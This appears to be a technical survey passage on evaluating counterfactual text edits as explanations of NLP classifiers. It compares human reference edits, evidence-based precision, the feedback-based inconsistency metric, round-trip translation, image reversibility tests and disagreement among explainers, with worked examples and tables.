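| Editor | Flip rate | Rise in target probability | Distance | Perplexity | Text quality |
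|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 81% | 0.80 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
| Crowd | 85% | 0.84 | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |
| MiCE | 100% | 0.91 | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97% | 0.96 | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 0.70 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| Llama-2 | 70% | 0.69 | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |

The human edits are the smallest and score better than MiCE's on both fluency measures, but MiCE and GBDA flip more labels. MiCE has the highest flip rate but not the largest rise in target probability, because some of its edits only just push the probability past the point where the label changes. For every other editor, including the humans, the target probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier is overconfident.

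Llama-2's distance is uncertain, since a second table by Nguyen and colleagues gives 58.0 for what seems to be the same setting. GPT-3.5 also rates Llama-2's text quality above that of both human groups, which makes it hard to treat human writing as the upper limit. Mistral-7B, an open model that Nguyen and colleagues tested as a cheaper judge, also puts Llama-2 first on all three qualities. The two judges rank the editors almost identically, although their ratings of individual texts correlate only at 0.4 to 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that language models may be biased when they judge such text.

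On SNLI, where the only human edits come from crowd workers, the BERT classifier is 90 percent accurate. The crowd edits flipped 75 percent of the classifier's labels, compared with 85 percent for MiCE, 94 percent for GBDA, and 39 percent each for CREST and Llama-2. CREST's successful edits were the smallest, at 3.53 tokens compared with 4.06 for the crowd.

### Why some human edits do not flip the label

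Nguyen and colleagues blame the classifier for the missing flips because they consider human edits the gold standard, which ought to flip every label. The classifier's ordinary error rate could account for all the missing flips. With two labels, a perfect human edit flips the prediction if the classifier is right about both versions of the review or wrong about both. Suppose it is wrong about 11 percent of the originals and 11 percent of the edits. The flip rate is then 78 percent (100 − 11 − 11) if the errors never fall on the same pair, about 80 percent (0.89² + 0.11²) if they are independent, and 100 percent if they always fall on the same pair. The observed rates of 81 and 85 percent lie within this range.

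The calculation assumes that edited reviews are as easy to classify as originals, but they may be harder. Gardner and colleagues tested another BERT classifier, which labeled 93.8 percent of the originals correctly but only 84.2 percent of the expert edits. It labeled both versions correctly in 77.8 percent of pairs. This is about the lowest figure those two accuracies allow, so the classifier was almost never wrong about both versions, and when it made a mistake, it nearly always gave them the same label. People who had not written the edits scored 94.3 percent on a sample of originals and 93.9 percent on the edited versions of those reviews, so bad editing doesn't explain the classifier's drop in accuracy.

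But the failed edits are no better as explanations if the classifier is to blame. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the original review attacks a film for misusing quantum mechanics. A crowd worker changed "nonsensical ideas" to "wise ideas" and added a closing sentence recommending the film to everyone. The expert made more changes throughout the review. BERT classified both versions as negative. MiCE flipped the label with a garbled rewrite that calls the film "excellent" in its first sentence. The MiCE version is worse English, but it is the only one of the three that shows what would change BERT's prediction.

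### Using one human text as the answer key

The expert's and the crowd worker's versions of a review are 38.7 tokens apart on average, further from each other than either is from the original. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the distances between all the versions, this time including edits that failed to flip the label. The last column below is a rough measure of overlap, calculated from their measurements by adding the two edits' distances from the original and subtracting the distance between the edits. A word that both editors replaced adds 2 if they chose the same replacement and 1 if not.

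| Version | Distance from original | Distance from expert's edit | Overlap with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited review | 0 | 28.2 | 0 |
| Crowd | 24.3 | 38.9 | 13.6 |
| MiCE | 38.8 | 58.9 | 8.1 |
| Llama-2 | 59.2 | 73.0 | 14.4 |
| GBDA | 64.2 | 82.9 | 9.5 |
| CREST | 75.0 | 89.8 | 13.4 |

If we scored edits by their distance from the expert's text, an editor that changed nothing would score best, and the crowd worker would come second. Measuring distance from the crowd worker's text gives the same absurd result, since the unedited review is only 24.3 tokens away from it. Adding more human versions wouldn't obviously help, because the original is close to all of them.

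Nguyen and colleagues conclude that MiCE is the best automatic substitute for human edits because its texts are closest to them. But MiCE's texts are close mainly because it changes the least. Its edits overlap less with the expert's than any other editor's do. Larger edits overlap more by chance, but Llama-2 is slightly ahead of MiCE even relative to edit size, with 24 percent against 21. The GBDA row is doubtful. Nearly all of GBDA's edits flipped the label, so their average distance from the original should be about 46, as in the first table.

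Comparing the changed words avoids rewarding an editor that does nothing, but it needs a realistic ceiling. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers revise each review and measured their agreement by dividing the number of positions both changed by the number either changed. Agreement averaged only 25.5 percent, with 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2 percent for the longest ones. If both workers changed equally many positions, 25.5 percent means that each changed about 41 percent of the positions the other changed. MiCE's 30 percent should be compared with roughly that figure rather than with 100 percent.

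### Checking edits against marked evidence

An annotator who marks evidence doesn't have to choose a replacement, so this method avoids one source of disagreement. Kalyvas and colleagues used two datasets from ERASER, a benchmark in which people have marked the words that justify each label. One contains film reviews. The other, e-SNLI, contains sentence pairs, and the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Their score, *evidence-supported modification precision* (ESMP), works as follows:

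1. Align the original with the edited text, using the shortest sequence of replacements, deletions and insertions.
2. Count the changes that fall inside marked evidence (TP) and the changes that fall outside it (FP).
3. Calculate ESMP = TP / (TP + FP).

They chose not to measure how much of the marked evidence the edit covers, because that would reward larger edits. ESMP can still disagree with the classifier. For example, in the toy review "The plot was dull but the acting was superb", annotators might mark "the acting was superb" as the evidence for a positive label.

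| Edit | ESMP | Does the toy classifier's label change? |
|---|---|---|
| replace "superb" with "wooden" | 1 | yes |
| insert "not" before "superb" | 1 | no |
| replace "dull" with "dreadful" | 0 | yes |

They tested ten models, four from the Llama-3 family (1 to 70 billion parameters) and six from Qwen-2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion). Each model edited inputs to change its own prediction. The table compares the smallest and largest model of each family, with results averaged over three kinds of prompt.

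| Task and family | Flip rate, smallest → largest | ESMP, smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama | 4% → 89% | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| Reviews, Qwen | 12% → 87% | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| e-SNLI, Llama | 20% → 89% | 0.26 → 0.51 |
| e-SNLI, Qwen | 51% → 94% | 0.34 → 0.50 |

ESMP rises by about 0.03 each time model size doubles. The highest score in any setting is 0.61, from the largest Qwen model on reviews, so even there about four in ten changes fell outside the marked evidence.

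Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models explain themselves through evidence closer to what people would use, but their results support a weaker claim. An editor that changed words at random would have an ESMP about equal to the share of the text that people marked, and the paper doesn't report a score for such an editor. With the plain prompt, the smallest Llama model flipped only 3 percent of the reviews but still had an ESMP of 0.33, which could be entirely due to chance. The trend also comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that a given model's edits are more likely to flip the label when they change the text people marked.

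The prompt that made a model name its evidence before editing gave the highest ESMP in 15 of 20 settings. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised the flip rate in 11 settings and lowered it in 9, although Kalyvas and colleagues say that it lowered the rate. The rate fell consistently only in the three largest Qwen models, where it fell on both tasks. On reviews, the 32-billion-parameter model's ESMP rose from 0.43 to 0.60 while its flip rate fell from 92 to 82 percent. An evaluator using only ESMP would have preferred the prompt that explained this model less reliably. Kalyvas and colleagues warn that such edits may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision.

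Treviso and colleagues evaluate highlighted words with two separate measures. The first is agreement with the words that people marked, which they call *plausibility*, and the second is how often rewriting the highlighted words flips the prediction. ESMP measures plausibility in this sense.

### What people change and what classifiers use

The main objection to all these references is that people edit the words that carry the meaning for them, while a classifier may rely on other words. Kaushik and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they trained linear classifiers, which work like the toy classifier. Words such as "romantic", "life" and "my" counted strongly toward a positive label, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" toward a negative one, but the crowd workers never edited these words. An edit that flips such a classifier by replacing "horror" with "romantic" would be a good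 explanation, like MiCE's change of a rating from 7/10 to 4/10, but it would score badly on overlap with the human edits.

Kaushik and colleagues also removed the edited passages from the training reviews and trained new classifiers on the remaining text. Three of the simpler classifiers labeled 58 to 60 percent of complete test reviews correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The unedited words therefore carry some information about the label that a classifier can use. A BERT classifier trained the same way did no better than guessing.

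The objection matters more for some classifiers and tasks than for others. A linear classifier trained on the 1,707 original reviews was 80.0 percent accurate on original test reviews but only 51.0 percent accurate on crowd workers' revisions of them. BERT, trained on the same reviews, scored 87.4 and 82.2 percent. Human edits are a much better guide to how BERT classifies sentiment than to how the linear classifier does. They are a poor guide to BERT on SNLI. After training on 500,000 examples, it was 90.4 percent accurate on the original pairs but only 54.3 percent accurate on pairs whose first sentence workers had revised.

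An evaluator can check in advance which human edits flip the label by running them through the classifier. An edit that doesn't flip the label should not serve as a reference for that input. One that does may still flip it for reasons its writer didn't intend. For example, people changed ratings, such as from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, usually along with other words. If the classifier responded only to the number, the other changes would be irrelevant to its decision, but an overlap score would still count them.

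### What human edits remain good for

Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits to test whether a classifier follows the correct label when the meaning changes, and human edits suit that purpose well. Failing the test is informative, but passing it proves little because annotators can write only a few of the possible variants. Human edits are also useful training data. A BERT classifier trained on 3,400 original and revised reviews was 85.1 percent accurate on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0 percent for one trained on the same number of originals. Other researchers use human edits to estimate concept effects, which are the changes in a classifier's output when one concept in the text changes.

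Kaushik and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to tell original reviews from human revisions, and it was correct 77.3 percent of the time. Since human edits can often be detected, an evaluation should not require a machine's edits to be indistinguishable from unedited reviews.

Human-written edits are most reliable for judging explanations when they are used to expose edits that are larger than necessary. If a crowd worker flips the classifier's prediction by changing 12 words and MiCE changes 30 on the same review, MiCE has missed a smaller edit. This holds whatever the worker thought the review meant, because the classifier's prediction did change. The edits have to be compared review by review, because MiCE's average of 38.5 tokens in CEval covers all the reviews, while the crowd's average of 25.0 covers only the 85 percent that the crowd flipped. Even so, for MiCE to match the crowd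 on that 85 percent, its edits to the remaining reviews would have to average about 115 tokens. That is more than half the length of an average review in this set, which is about 184 tokens, so MiCE almost certainly made unnecessarily large edits to many of the reviews.

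## Feeding an editor its own output: how the inconsistency metric works

A human-written edit can show that a machine's edit is larger than necessary, but most texts don't have one. Filandrianos and colleagues get a comparison edit without a human writer by running the editor twice. If the editor turns a review x into y and the classifier's label changes, then x is also a valid edit of y. The editor then receives y as input and returns z. If z is further from y than x is, the editor has missed a smaller edit.

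The idea comes from back-translation, where someone checks a translation by translating it back into the original language. In one example, MiCE changes "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!". Reversing that edit requires changing only one word, but when MiCE is given the second sentence, it also adds a stray space, so its edit is larger than the one already known to exist.

### The procedure and the score

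Take the toy review again, "The plot was dull but the acting was superb", whose word weights add up to 1. An editor replaces "superb" with "wooden", which brings the sum to −2 and flips the label at a distance of 1. Here are four things the editor might do when it gets the new review back:

| Second edit | New sum | New label | Distance | Increase over the first edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace "wooden" with "superb" | 1 | positive | 1 | 0 |
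| replace "dull" with "brilliant" (+2) | 1 | positive | 1 | 0 |
| replace "dull" with "decent" (+0.5) and "wooden" with "fine" (+0.5) | 1 | positive | 2 | 1 |
| replace "dull" with "decent" | −0.5 | negative | 1 | 0 |

The editor can score zero without restoring the original review. Praising the plot is as small an edit as restoring the praise for the acting, and both score zero. Only the third edit scores above zero, because it changes two words when changing one would be enough. The fourth edit scores zero even though it doesn't flip the label.

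In symbols, with y = f(x) and z = f(y), the inconsistency of an editor f on a text x is

inc(f, x) = max(0, d(z, y) − d(y, x))

where d is a distance between texts, here the number of word edits. The formula counts decreases as zero because a smaller second edit may be a better edit, or it may simply have changed too little.

An evaluator can keep going by feeding z back, then the result of that, and so on. Write f₀(x) for the original text and fᵢ(x) for the text after i edits. The average over n comparisons is

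inc@n(f, x) = (1/n) × Σ inc(f, fᵢ(x)), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

The paper's own equation puts two texts inside the brackets, inc(fᵢ₊₁(x), fᵢ(x)), which doesn't fit its definition of inc as a function of an editor and a text. The version above fits both the definition and the surrounding explanation. For example, suppose that four edits in a row have distances of 3, 5, 4 and 6:

| Edit | Distance from the previous text | Increase | Average so far |
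|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | inc@1 = 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | inc@2 = 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | inc@3 = 1.33 |

Making n comparisons takes n + 1 edits. Filandrianos and colleagues tested three editors, MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler, and applied each one ten times, so their longest average is inc@9. They then averaged the scores over all texts in the test set.

Some editors return many candidates for each text, so the procedure needs a rule for choosing which one to feed back. Filandrianos and colleagues chose the smallest edit that flipped the label. If none did, they fed back the smallest edit anyway, because an editor that fails at one step sometimes succeeds at a later one. They also recorded the flip rate and perplexity at each step to see whether an editor keeps flipping labels and whether its texts become less fluent.

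This flip rate after n steps differs from flip@k, which counts repeated attempts on the same text. "Feedback" also means something different in *iFlip*, which never edits back toward the original label.

### Why an increase proves that the editor missed something

Let m(y) be the distance from y to the nearest acceptable edit of y, meaning one that flips the label, reads fluently and respects the editor's own rules. Nobody knows m(y). But if x is an acceptable edit of y, the nearest one can't be further away than x:

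m(y) ≤ d(y, x)

The excess in the second edit is d(z, y) − m(y). Replacing m(y) with something at least as large can only make the difference smaller or leave it unchanged, so

d(z, y) − m(y) ≥ d(z, y) − d(y, x).

If the right-hand side is positive, it equals inc(f, x), and the editor has overshot by at least that many words. Otherwise, inc(f, x) is zero, which is still a lower bound on the overshoot as long as z is acceptable, because no acceptable edit can be closer than the nearest one. An editor that always found the nearest acceptable edit would therefore always score zero.

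The excess can be much larger than the score. If the first edit changed three words, the second changed five, and changing one word would have been enough to flip y, inc is 2 but the true excess is 4. Filandrianos and colleagues correctly write that an editor with inc@1 = x missed the best edit by at least x tokens on average. Later they describe inconsistency as the average number of tokens changed beyond those needed, which is too strong because it omits "at least".

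Mayne and colleagues could measure the exact excess only by having a model label every possible input. The feedback test gives a weaker result, but it works on full-length reviews and needs only one more run of the editor.

### Conditions for the proof

Filandrianos and colleagues state three assumptions: x exists, edits are reversible, and the distance is the same in both directions. The proof also requires that the first edit flipped the label and that the second edit is allowed to flip it back. They don't list these two conditions, and their experiments don't always meet them.

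The inconsistency metric should use a distance that is the same in both directions. Raw edit distance meets this requirement, because undoing a deletion takes one insertion, but dividing it by the length of the text being edited breaks the symmetry. If an editor deletes five words from a ten-word text x and then restores all five, the distance is 5/10 = 0.5 for the first edit and 5/5 = 1 for the second. The editor gets an inconsistency of 0.5 even though it has returned exactly to x. Dividing by the length of the longer text avoids this, since both distances are then 0.5.

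**The metric assumes that the first edit flipped the label.** If y has the same label as x, then x is not a valid edit of y, so even a perfect second edit can score above zero. Suppose that no word in the toy classifier has a weight below −3. "A superb cast, a superb script and a superb score" has a sum of 6. An editor replaces "score" with "soundtrack", which also has weight 0, so the label stays positive at a distance of 1. The editor then replaces two of the three uses of "superb" with "dreadful", which flips the label with a sum of −4. One word edit can lower the sum by at most 5, so two is the smallest number that works, but the formula still gives 2 − 1 = 1.

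This is a practical problem because the selection rule feeds failed edits back to the editor. TextFooler flipped only 62 percent of the IMDb reviews at the first step, so the guarantee about positive scores does not hold for the other 38 percent. An evaluator can restore it by averaging only over comparisons where the earlier edit flipped the label, and reporting how many comparisons were excluded.

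With two labels, flipping y always means returning to the label of x. With more than two, whether the edit may return to that label depends on the editor. Polyjuice and TextFooler may produce any new label in this test, so x remains a valid answer. MiCE needs a target label, and Filandrianos and colleagues followed its default of choosing the classifier's second most likely label. Suppose MiCE turns a sport article into a business article, and the classifier's second choice for the new text is world news. The original sport article then has the wrong label, and the distance to it gives no information about how far away the nearest world-news article is.

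This affects their other dataset, Newsgroups, which has 20 topics. They attribute MiCE's higher inconsistency there to its harder task, since reaching one particular label is at least as hard as reaching any new one. But some of the increases may not be evidence of missed edits. A small edit probably often leaves the old label in second place, but this isn't guaranteed. Setting the target to the previous text's label would fix the problem.

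Filandrianos and colleagues assume that every textual edit can be reversed, but an editor's rules may prevent it from returning to x. TextFooler, for instance, takes replacements from a list of each word's nearest neighbors, and these lists don't have to be mutual. "Sterling" may be among the 50 words closest to "superb" even if "superb" is not among the 50 closest to "sterling". TextFooler could then replace "superb" with "sterling" but couldn't directly reverse the swap. A positive score would still show that a closer text flips the label, but not that TextFooler was allowed to produce it.

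The original review meets the fluency requirement because a person wrote it, but from the second comparison onward the reference is one of the editor's own outputs. If the first edit was garbled, a later edit that uses more words to be readable can score as inconsistent. The classifier must also be stable. A language model that samples its answers might label x positive on one run and negative on the next, in which case x may no longer be a valid edit of y.

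### Why a score of zero proves little

Filandrianos and colleagues state that a score of zero doesn't show an editor to be optimal. The formula makes it easy to construct bad editors that score zero. The examples below are not from their paper.

An editor that returns every text unchanged has a distance of zero at every step, so its inconsistency is always zero. Its flip rate is zero too, which is why an evaluator should never report inconsistency alone.

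A very large first edit also makes the test almost impossible to fail. Suppose an editor deletes 150 words from a 200-word review and flips the label. Any second edit of up to 150 words then scores zero, which is a perfect score. The editor could change 20 words where one would have been enough, or even replace all 50 remaining words, and still score zero. Polyjuice comes close to this on IMDb, where the original reviews average 204 tokens and its edited versions average only 29.

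Longer chains do not solve the problem, because inc@n measures changes in edit size. An editor that changes exactly 40 words at every step scores zero, even if two words would always have been enough. An editor that alternates between two and four words makes far smaller edits but scores worse, because its increases are 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and its inc@n settles at 1.

The total increase minus the total decrease equals the last distance minus the first. In a long chain whose distances stay within some range, the two totals must nearly cancel, so the long-run value of inc@n is about half the average absolute change in edit size from one step to the next. Each increase still proves that the editor missed a smaller edit, but inc@n reflects how steady the edit sizes are more than how large they are.

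The feedback test, like the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, has only "negative predictive power". It can show that an edit is too large but not that it is small enough.

### The bound applies to edited texts

The first edit, from x to y, is the explanation of the classifier's prediction for x. The score inc(f, x) is a lower bound on how much larger the second edit, from y to z, is than it needs to be. The score uses the first edit only for comparison, so making the first edit smaller can make the score worse.

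Suppose an editor changes ten words in its first edit and six when it edits the result back, giving an inconsistency of 0. Its developers improve it until the first edit changes only two words, while the second still changes six. The explanation that users see is now five times smaller, but the inconsistency has risen to 4. The new score correctly reflects that the second edit is too large. The old second edit may have been just as wasteful, but the metric couldn't detect this because the first edit changed ten words. Differences in inc@1 between two editors therefore partly reflect the sizes of their first edits.

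An editor may also perform differently on edited texts than on ordinary ones. Filandrianos and colleagues suspect that remnants of the original review make it easier for MiCE to return to the original label than to leave it. If leaving takes 12 words and returning takes 5, the distances run 12, 5, 12, 5. Then inc@1 is 0 and inc@2 is 3.5, so a single comparison would not reveal the pattern. In their tests, MiCE flipped every original IMDb review but only 86 percent of the texts it received after repeated feedback, which shows that its performance on original reviews doesn't carry over.

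The same chain of texts could also show that the first edit of x was larger than necessary, although Filandrianos and colleagues don't use it this way. With two labels, any later output whose label differs from that of x is another valid edit of x. If f₁(x) is 12 words from x and such an output, f₃(x), is only 7 words from x, the first edit changed at least 5 words too many. Checking this only requires measuring distances between texts the evaluator already has. Later outputs may rarely be closer to x than the first edit, but when one is, it shows that the explanation a user would actually receive changed more than it had to.

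### What happened with round-trip translation

People who can't read a foreign language have long used back-translation, also called round-trip translation, to check translation software. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives three reasons why this can mislead:

- If the final text is bad, the fault may lie in either translation. An online system turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, then turned that into "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".
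- A bad translation can come back perfect. "Tit for tat" became the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", which came back as "tit for tat".
- Even two good human translators wouldn't normally reproduce the original word for word.

Somers tested the method with five free translation systems and four texts of about 100 sentences each. He scored both the forward translations and the round trips with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference. The two sets of scores correlated at −0.04. With a different measure of word overlap, the correlation was 0.61, which he still considered too weak to be useful. He attributes the weak correlations to systems translating word for word when they can't analyze a sentence, because a word-for-word translation is easy to reverse even when it is nearly unreadable.

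The feedback test avoids some of these problems. It requires only that the editor's second edit be no larger than its first, not that it restore the original text. It also shows which edit is at fault, since a positive score under the conditions above means that the second edit was larger than necessary. In round-trip translation, finding the faulty direction can take a lot of work. *SemMT* (2020), which uses round trips to find errors in translation software, reports that its developers did this by hand for 265 mistranslations.

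The "tit for tat" problem does carry over, because a bad first edit can be followed by a second edit that has an inconsistency of zero. The problem of an editor that changes nothing carries over too. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) found a correlation of only 0.07 between its initial round-trip scores and human ratings. One cause was that the system sometimes copied the English sentence instead of translating it, mostly when the sentence consisted of names. A copied sentence is already in English, so the round trip looks successful.

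TextFooler had the lowest inconsistency of the three editors tested. Filandrianos and colleagues credit its controlled way of choosing replacements. Somers's account of word-for-word translation also suggests that the score may be low because swapping single words for near-synonyms is easy to reverse, whether or not the edit was a good explanation.

Later research has been more favorable to round-trip translation. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) argues that BLEU was the wrong measure for judging it, and cites a 2010 study that found a significant positive correlation between human ratings of round-trip and one-way translations. In *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues found that the method works for neural translation systems, although it had failed for the older statistical ones.

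In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested three large language models, each in two versions. The round-trip scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena, a site where people rate different models' answers. This correlation comes from only six data points, but it is far from Somers's −0.04. Skorobogat and colleagues also found that current models, when told to translate faithfully, reproduce awkward phrasing when translating back rather than tidying it up.

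The method is still much less reliable for single sentences than for whole systems. In its review of earlier work, *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reports that round-trip scores based on meaning correlated well with human ratings of systems but only weakly with ratings of sentences. It also warns that the backward system can recover the original meaning from a wrong translation, which hides the error.

In the feedback test, a positive score on a single text is a proof if the conditions hold, so it doesn't need to correlate with any other measure. Ranking editors by their average scores is harder to justify, because the averages depend on how large the first edits were. Translation researchers could check their rankings against human ratings. Filandrianos and colleagues did not make a similar check, so there is little evidence that an editor with a lower inc@n gives better explanations.

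### Reversing an edited image

Researchers who generate counterfactual images also have no known correct output to compare against. Their models take an image and show how it would look if one attribute, such as a person's hair color, were different. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2023) derives three tests from the axioms that define counterfactuals in causal theory.

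*Reversibility* is the closest to the feedback test. The model changes the attribute from a to b and then back to a, and the evaluator measures how far the final image is from the original. If p(x) is the result of one such cycle, the score after m cycles is

reversibility(m) = d(x, pᵐ(x)).

The other two tests are *composition* and *effectiveness*. In the composition test, the model sets the attribute to the value it already has, which should leave the image unchanged. In the effectiveness test, a separate classifier or program checks whether the attribute changed. An image model that always returned its input would score perfectly on reversibility and composition, so the effectiveness test is needed to catch this failure, as the flip rate is for text editors.

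Reversibility requires the model to return to x itself, which is reasonable only if each counterfactual image comes from exactly one original. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to establish for most real data, and they assume it for their demonstrations. The assumption is false for edits that flip a classifier's label. In the toy example, the editor that replaced "superb" with "wooden" and then "dull" with "brilliant" made the smallest possible edit each time. Its inconsistency is 0, but its final text differs from the original by two words, so it would score worse on a reversibility test.

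The two scores are related by the triangle inequality, which holds for edit distance and states that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Since d(z, y) ≤ d(z, x) + d(x, y), it follows that

inc(f, x) ≤ d(z, x).

The right-hand side is the reversibility distance after one cycle, so on that first comparison an editor that returns exactly to the original has an inconsistency of zero, and one that ends up two words away has an inconsistency of at most 2. Requiring exact reversal is a stricter test, but much of the extra strictness comes from penalizing editors for finding a different valid edit.

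Filandrianos and colleagues suggest training editors to make reversible edits. Monteiro and colleagues considered a similar constraint for one of their image models, but early experiments showed that it was redundant and made training more computationally demanding. That model was already penalized for changing images it should have left alone, so the result may not apply to text editors. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, highlight composition, effectiveness, minimality and realism among their measures, without mentioning reversibility.

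### Consistency as a score for classifiers

Papers on counterfactual edits also use the word "consistency" for a score that has nothing to do with feedback. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, call the term overloaded. They use it for the share of contrast sets in which a classifier labels every text correctly:

consistency = (contrast sets with every text labeled correctly) / (all contrast sets).

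This score evaluates the classifier and requires the true label of every text. Inconsistency, as Filandrianos and colleagues define it, evaluates the editor instead, using only the classifier's predictions. It is a number of words with no upper limit, so it can't be calculated by subtracting consistency, which is a percentage, from 100 percent.

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024), which introduced FIZLE, could easily confuse a reader on this point because it evaluates both edits and classifiers. It scores edits used as explanations by flip rate, similarity and edit distance. In a separate experiment, it uses consistency to test classifiers on edits that are supposed to keep the true label. For the expert-written IMDb edits, a DistilBERT classifier correctly labeled 96.31 percent of the originals and 84.84 percent of the edits, with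 a consistency of 81.56 percent.

Consistency depends heavily on accuracy. Johnson and Marasović therefore propose *relative consistency*. This is the probability that an equally accurate classifier, with its correct answers distributed at random, would be no more consistent than the one tested. When they analyzed earlier results, two models with nearly the same consistency (17.3 and 17.6 percent) had relative consistencies of about 0 and 97.8 percent.

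A classifier that gave every review the wrong sentiment would have a consistency of zero. An editor could still explain it perfectly by always finding the nearest text with the other predicted label, and that editor's inconsistency would also be zero.

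## Comparing the edits of different explainers

The feedback test takes its comparison edit from the editor under test, but other editors can supply one too. An evaluator runs several editors on the same review with the same classifier and compares their edits. If one editor flips the label with a smaller edit than another, the larger edit changed more than was necessary. When the editors agree, it is much less clear that they are right.

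### Positions, words and distances

Write P_A for the set of word positions that editor A changes in the original text. The overlap between two editors is the measure that Kaushik and colleagues used for pairs of crowd workers:

overlap(A, B) = |P_A ∩ P_B| / |P_A ∪ P_B|

If explainer A edits words 4 and 9 and explainer B edits words 4 and 12, they share one of the three edited positions, so their overlap is 1/3. An inserted word has no position in the original, so the evaluator needs a convention for insertions, such as numbering the gaps between words.

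Overlap is low whenever the edits differ greatly in size. If A changes only word 4 and B changes ten words including word 4, the overlap is 1/10, although B's edit covers everything in A's. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, use a one-way measure for tables of data, which is the share of A's changes that B does not make:

disagreement(A with B) = |P_A \ P_B| / |P_A|

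In this example, A's disagreement with B is 0 and B's with A is 0.9, which reveals that B's edit contains A's.

Large edits also overlap by chance, so an overlap score means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two editors each change a random fraction p of a long text, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p). That is 11 percent if each changes a fifth of the words and 43 percent if each changes three fifths. The second figure is well above the crowd workers' 25.5 percent.

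To compare the replacement words, the evaluator can count how often two editors choose the same replacement at the positions they both change. The third measure is how far each edit lies from the original. The three measures can give different results, as four edits of the toy review "The plot was dull but the acting was superb" show. Editor A replaces "superb" with "wooden", B replaces it with "fine", C replaces "dull" with "dreadful", and D makes both A's change and C's. All four edits flip the label.

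| Pair | Overlap of positions | Same word at shared positions | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 and 1 |
| A and C | 0 | no shared positions | 1 and 1 |
| A and D | 1/2 | 1 of 1 | 1 and 2 |

Some editors also give different results on different runs, so it helps to run each one twice before comparing it with others. If an editor's two runs have an overlap of only 0.4, an overlap of 0.35 with another editor is little evidence that the methods disagree.

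### The shortest edit in the pool

Suppose three editors flip the same prediction at distances of 3, 5 and 4. The shortest edit can then serve as the reference for the others. Subtracting its distance from each gives shortfalls of 0, 2 and 1:

shortfall(A, x) = d(x, x_A) − min d(x, x_B)

Here x_A is A's edit of x, and the minimum covers every editor B in the pool (including A) whose edit flips the label. This calculation is an inference from the definition of minimality, not an established metric.

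Like the inconsistency score, the shortfall is a lower bound on how much larger an edit is than necessary, but it applies to the explanation a user would receive.

The bound holds only if A's rules allow the shortest edit. TextFooler may use only near-synonyms, so penalizing it for missing "wooden" would be unfair. MiCE has to reach a particular target label, so it shouldn't be judged against an edit that reaches a different one. The evaluator also has to reject garbled edits before picking the shortest, or every explainer will be compared with an attack that ignores fluency.

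A shortfall of zero means only that no editor in the pool did better. Adding an editor can raise the other editors' shortfalls but never lower them, so figures from different pools are not comparable. If all the editors flip every text, average shortfall ranks them the same way as average edit distance, because the reference is the same for every editor and cancels out when one average is subtracted from another. However, the pool does show which edits were too large and supplies a smaller one for each.

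An evaluator can also enlarge the pool by undoing parts of each edit, which takes only one run of the classifier per attempt. Editor D changed both "dull" and "superb". The text keeps the new label when "dull" is restored, so half of D's edit was unnecessary.

### Eight answers for one credit applicant

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) used counterfactual algorithms to find what would have to change for a model to grant credit to an applicant it had refused. The application came from a tabular dataset with 14 features. The paper refers to ten algorithms, but its table lists nine. Four of these are versions of one algorithm, NICE, and another, GeCo, found no counterfactual. The shortfalls below, in numbers of features, are calculated from the other eight algorithms' counterfactuals.

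| Algorithm | Features changed | Number | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | other investments | 1 | 0 |
| SEDC | bank account | 1 | 0 |
| CBR | bank account, residence time | 2 | 1 |
| NICE (sparse) | residence time, job status, employment time, savings | 4 | 3 |
| NICE (prox) | the same four, plus age | 5 | 4 |
| NICE (plaus) | age, residence time, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings | 7 | 6 |
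| NICE (none) | the same seven, plus job status | 8 | 7 |
| WIT | all of them | 14 | 13 |

DiCE and SEDC tie for the shortest edit, and their edits don't overlap. SEDC's edit reverses the decision without changing the residence time, so CBR's change to the residence time wasn't needed for the reversal. That change may still have helped make the case realistic, which is what CBR is designed to do.

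The NICE rows show how an editor's rules limit the edits it can make. NICE takes its new values from the most similar training record with the other outcome. Here that record has the same values as the applicant for bank account and other investments, so NICE could not have made either of the one-feature edits. Even the version of NICE designed to change few features had to change four.

Half of the answers in the table set residence time, employment time and savings to exactly the same three values. All of these answers come from NICE and evidently copy the same record, so they don't show agreement between explainers.

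Goethals and colleagues conclude that one can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. In this example, that is true only because WIT changes every feature. The other seven explanations together change 10 of the 14 features, and none changes the applicant's sex.

### Disagreement on a larger scale

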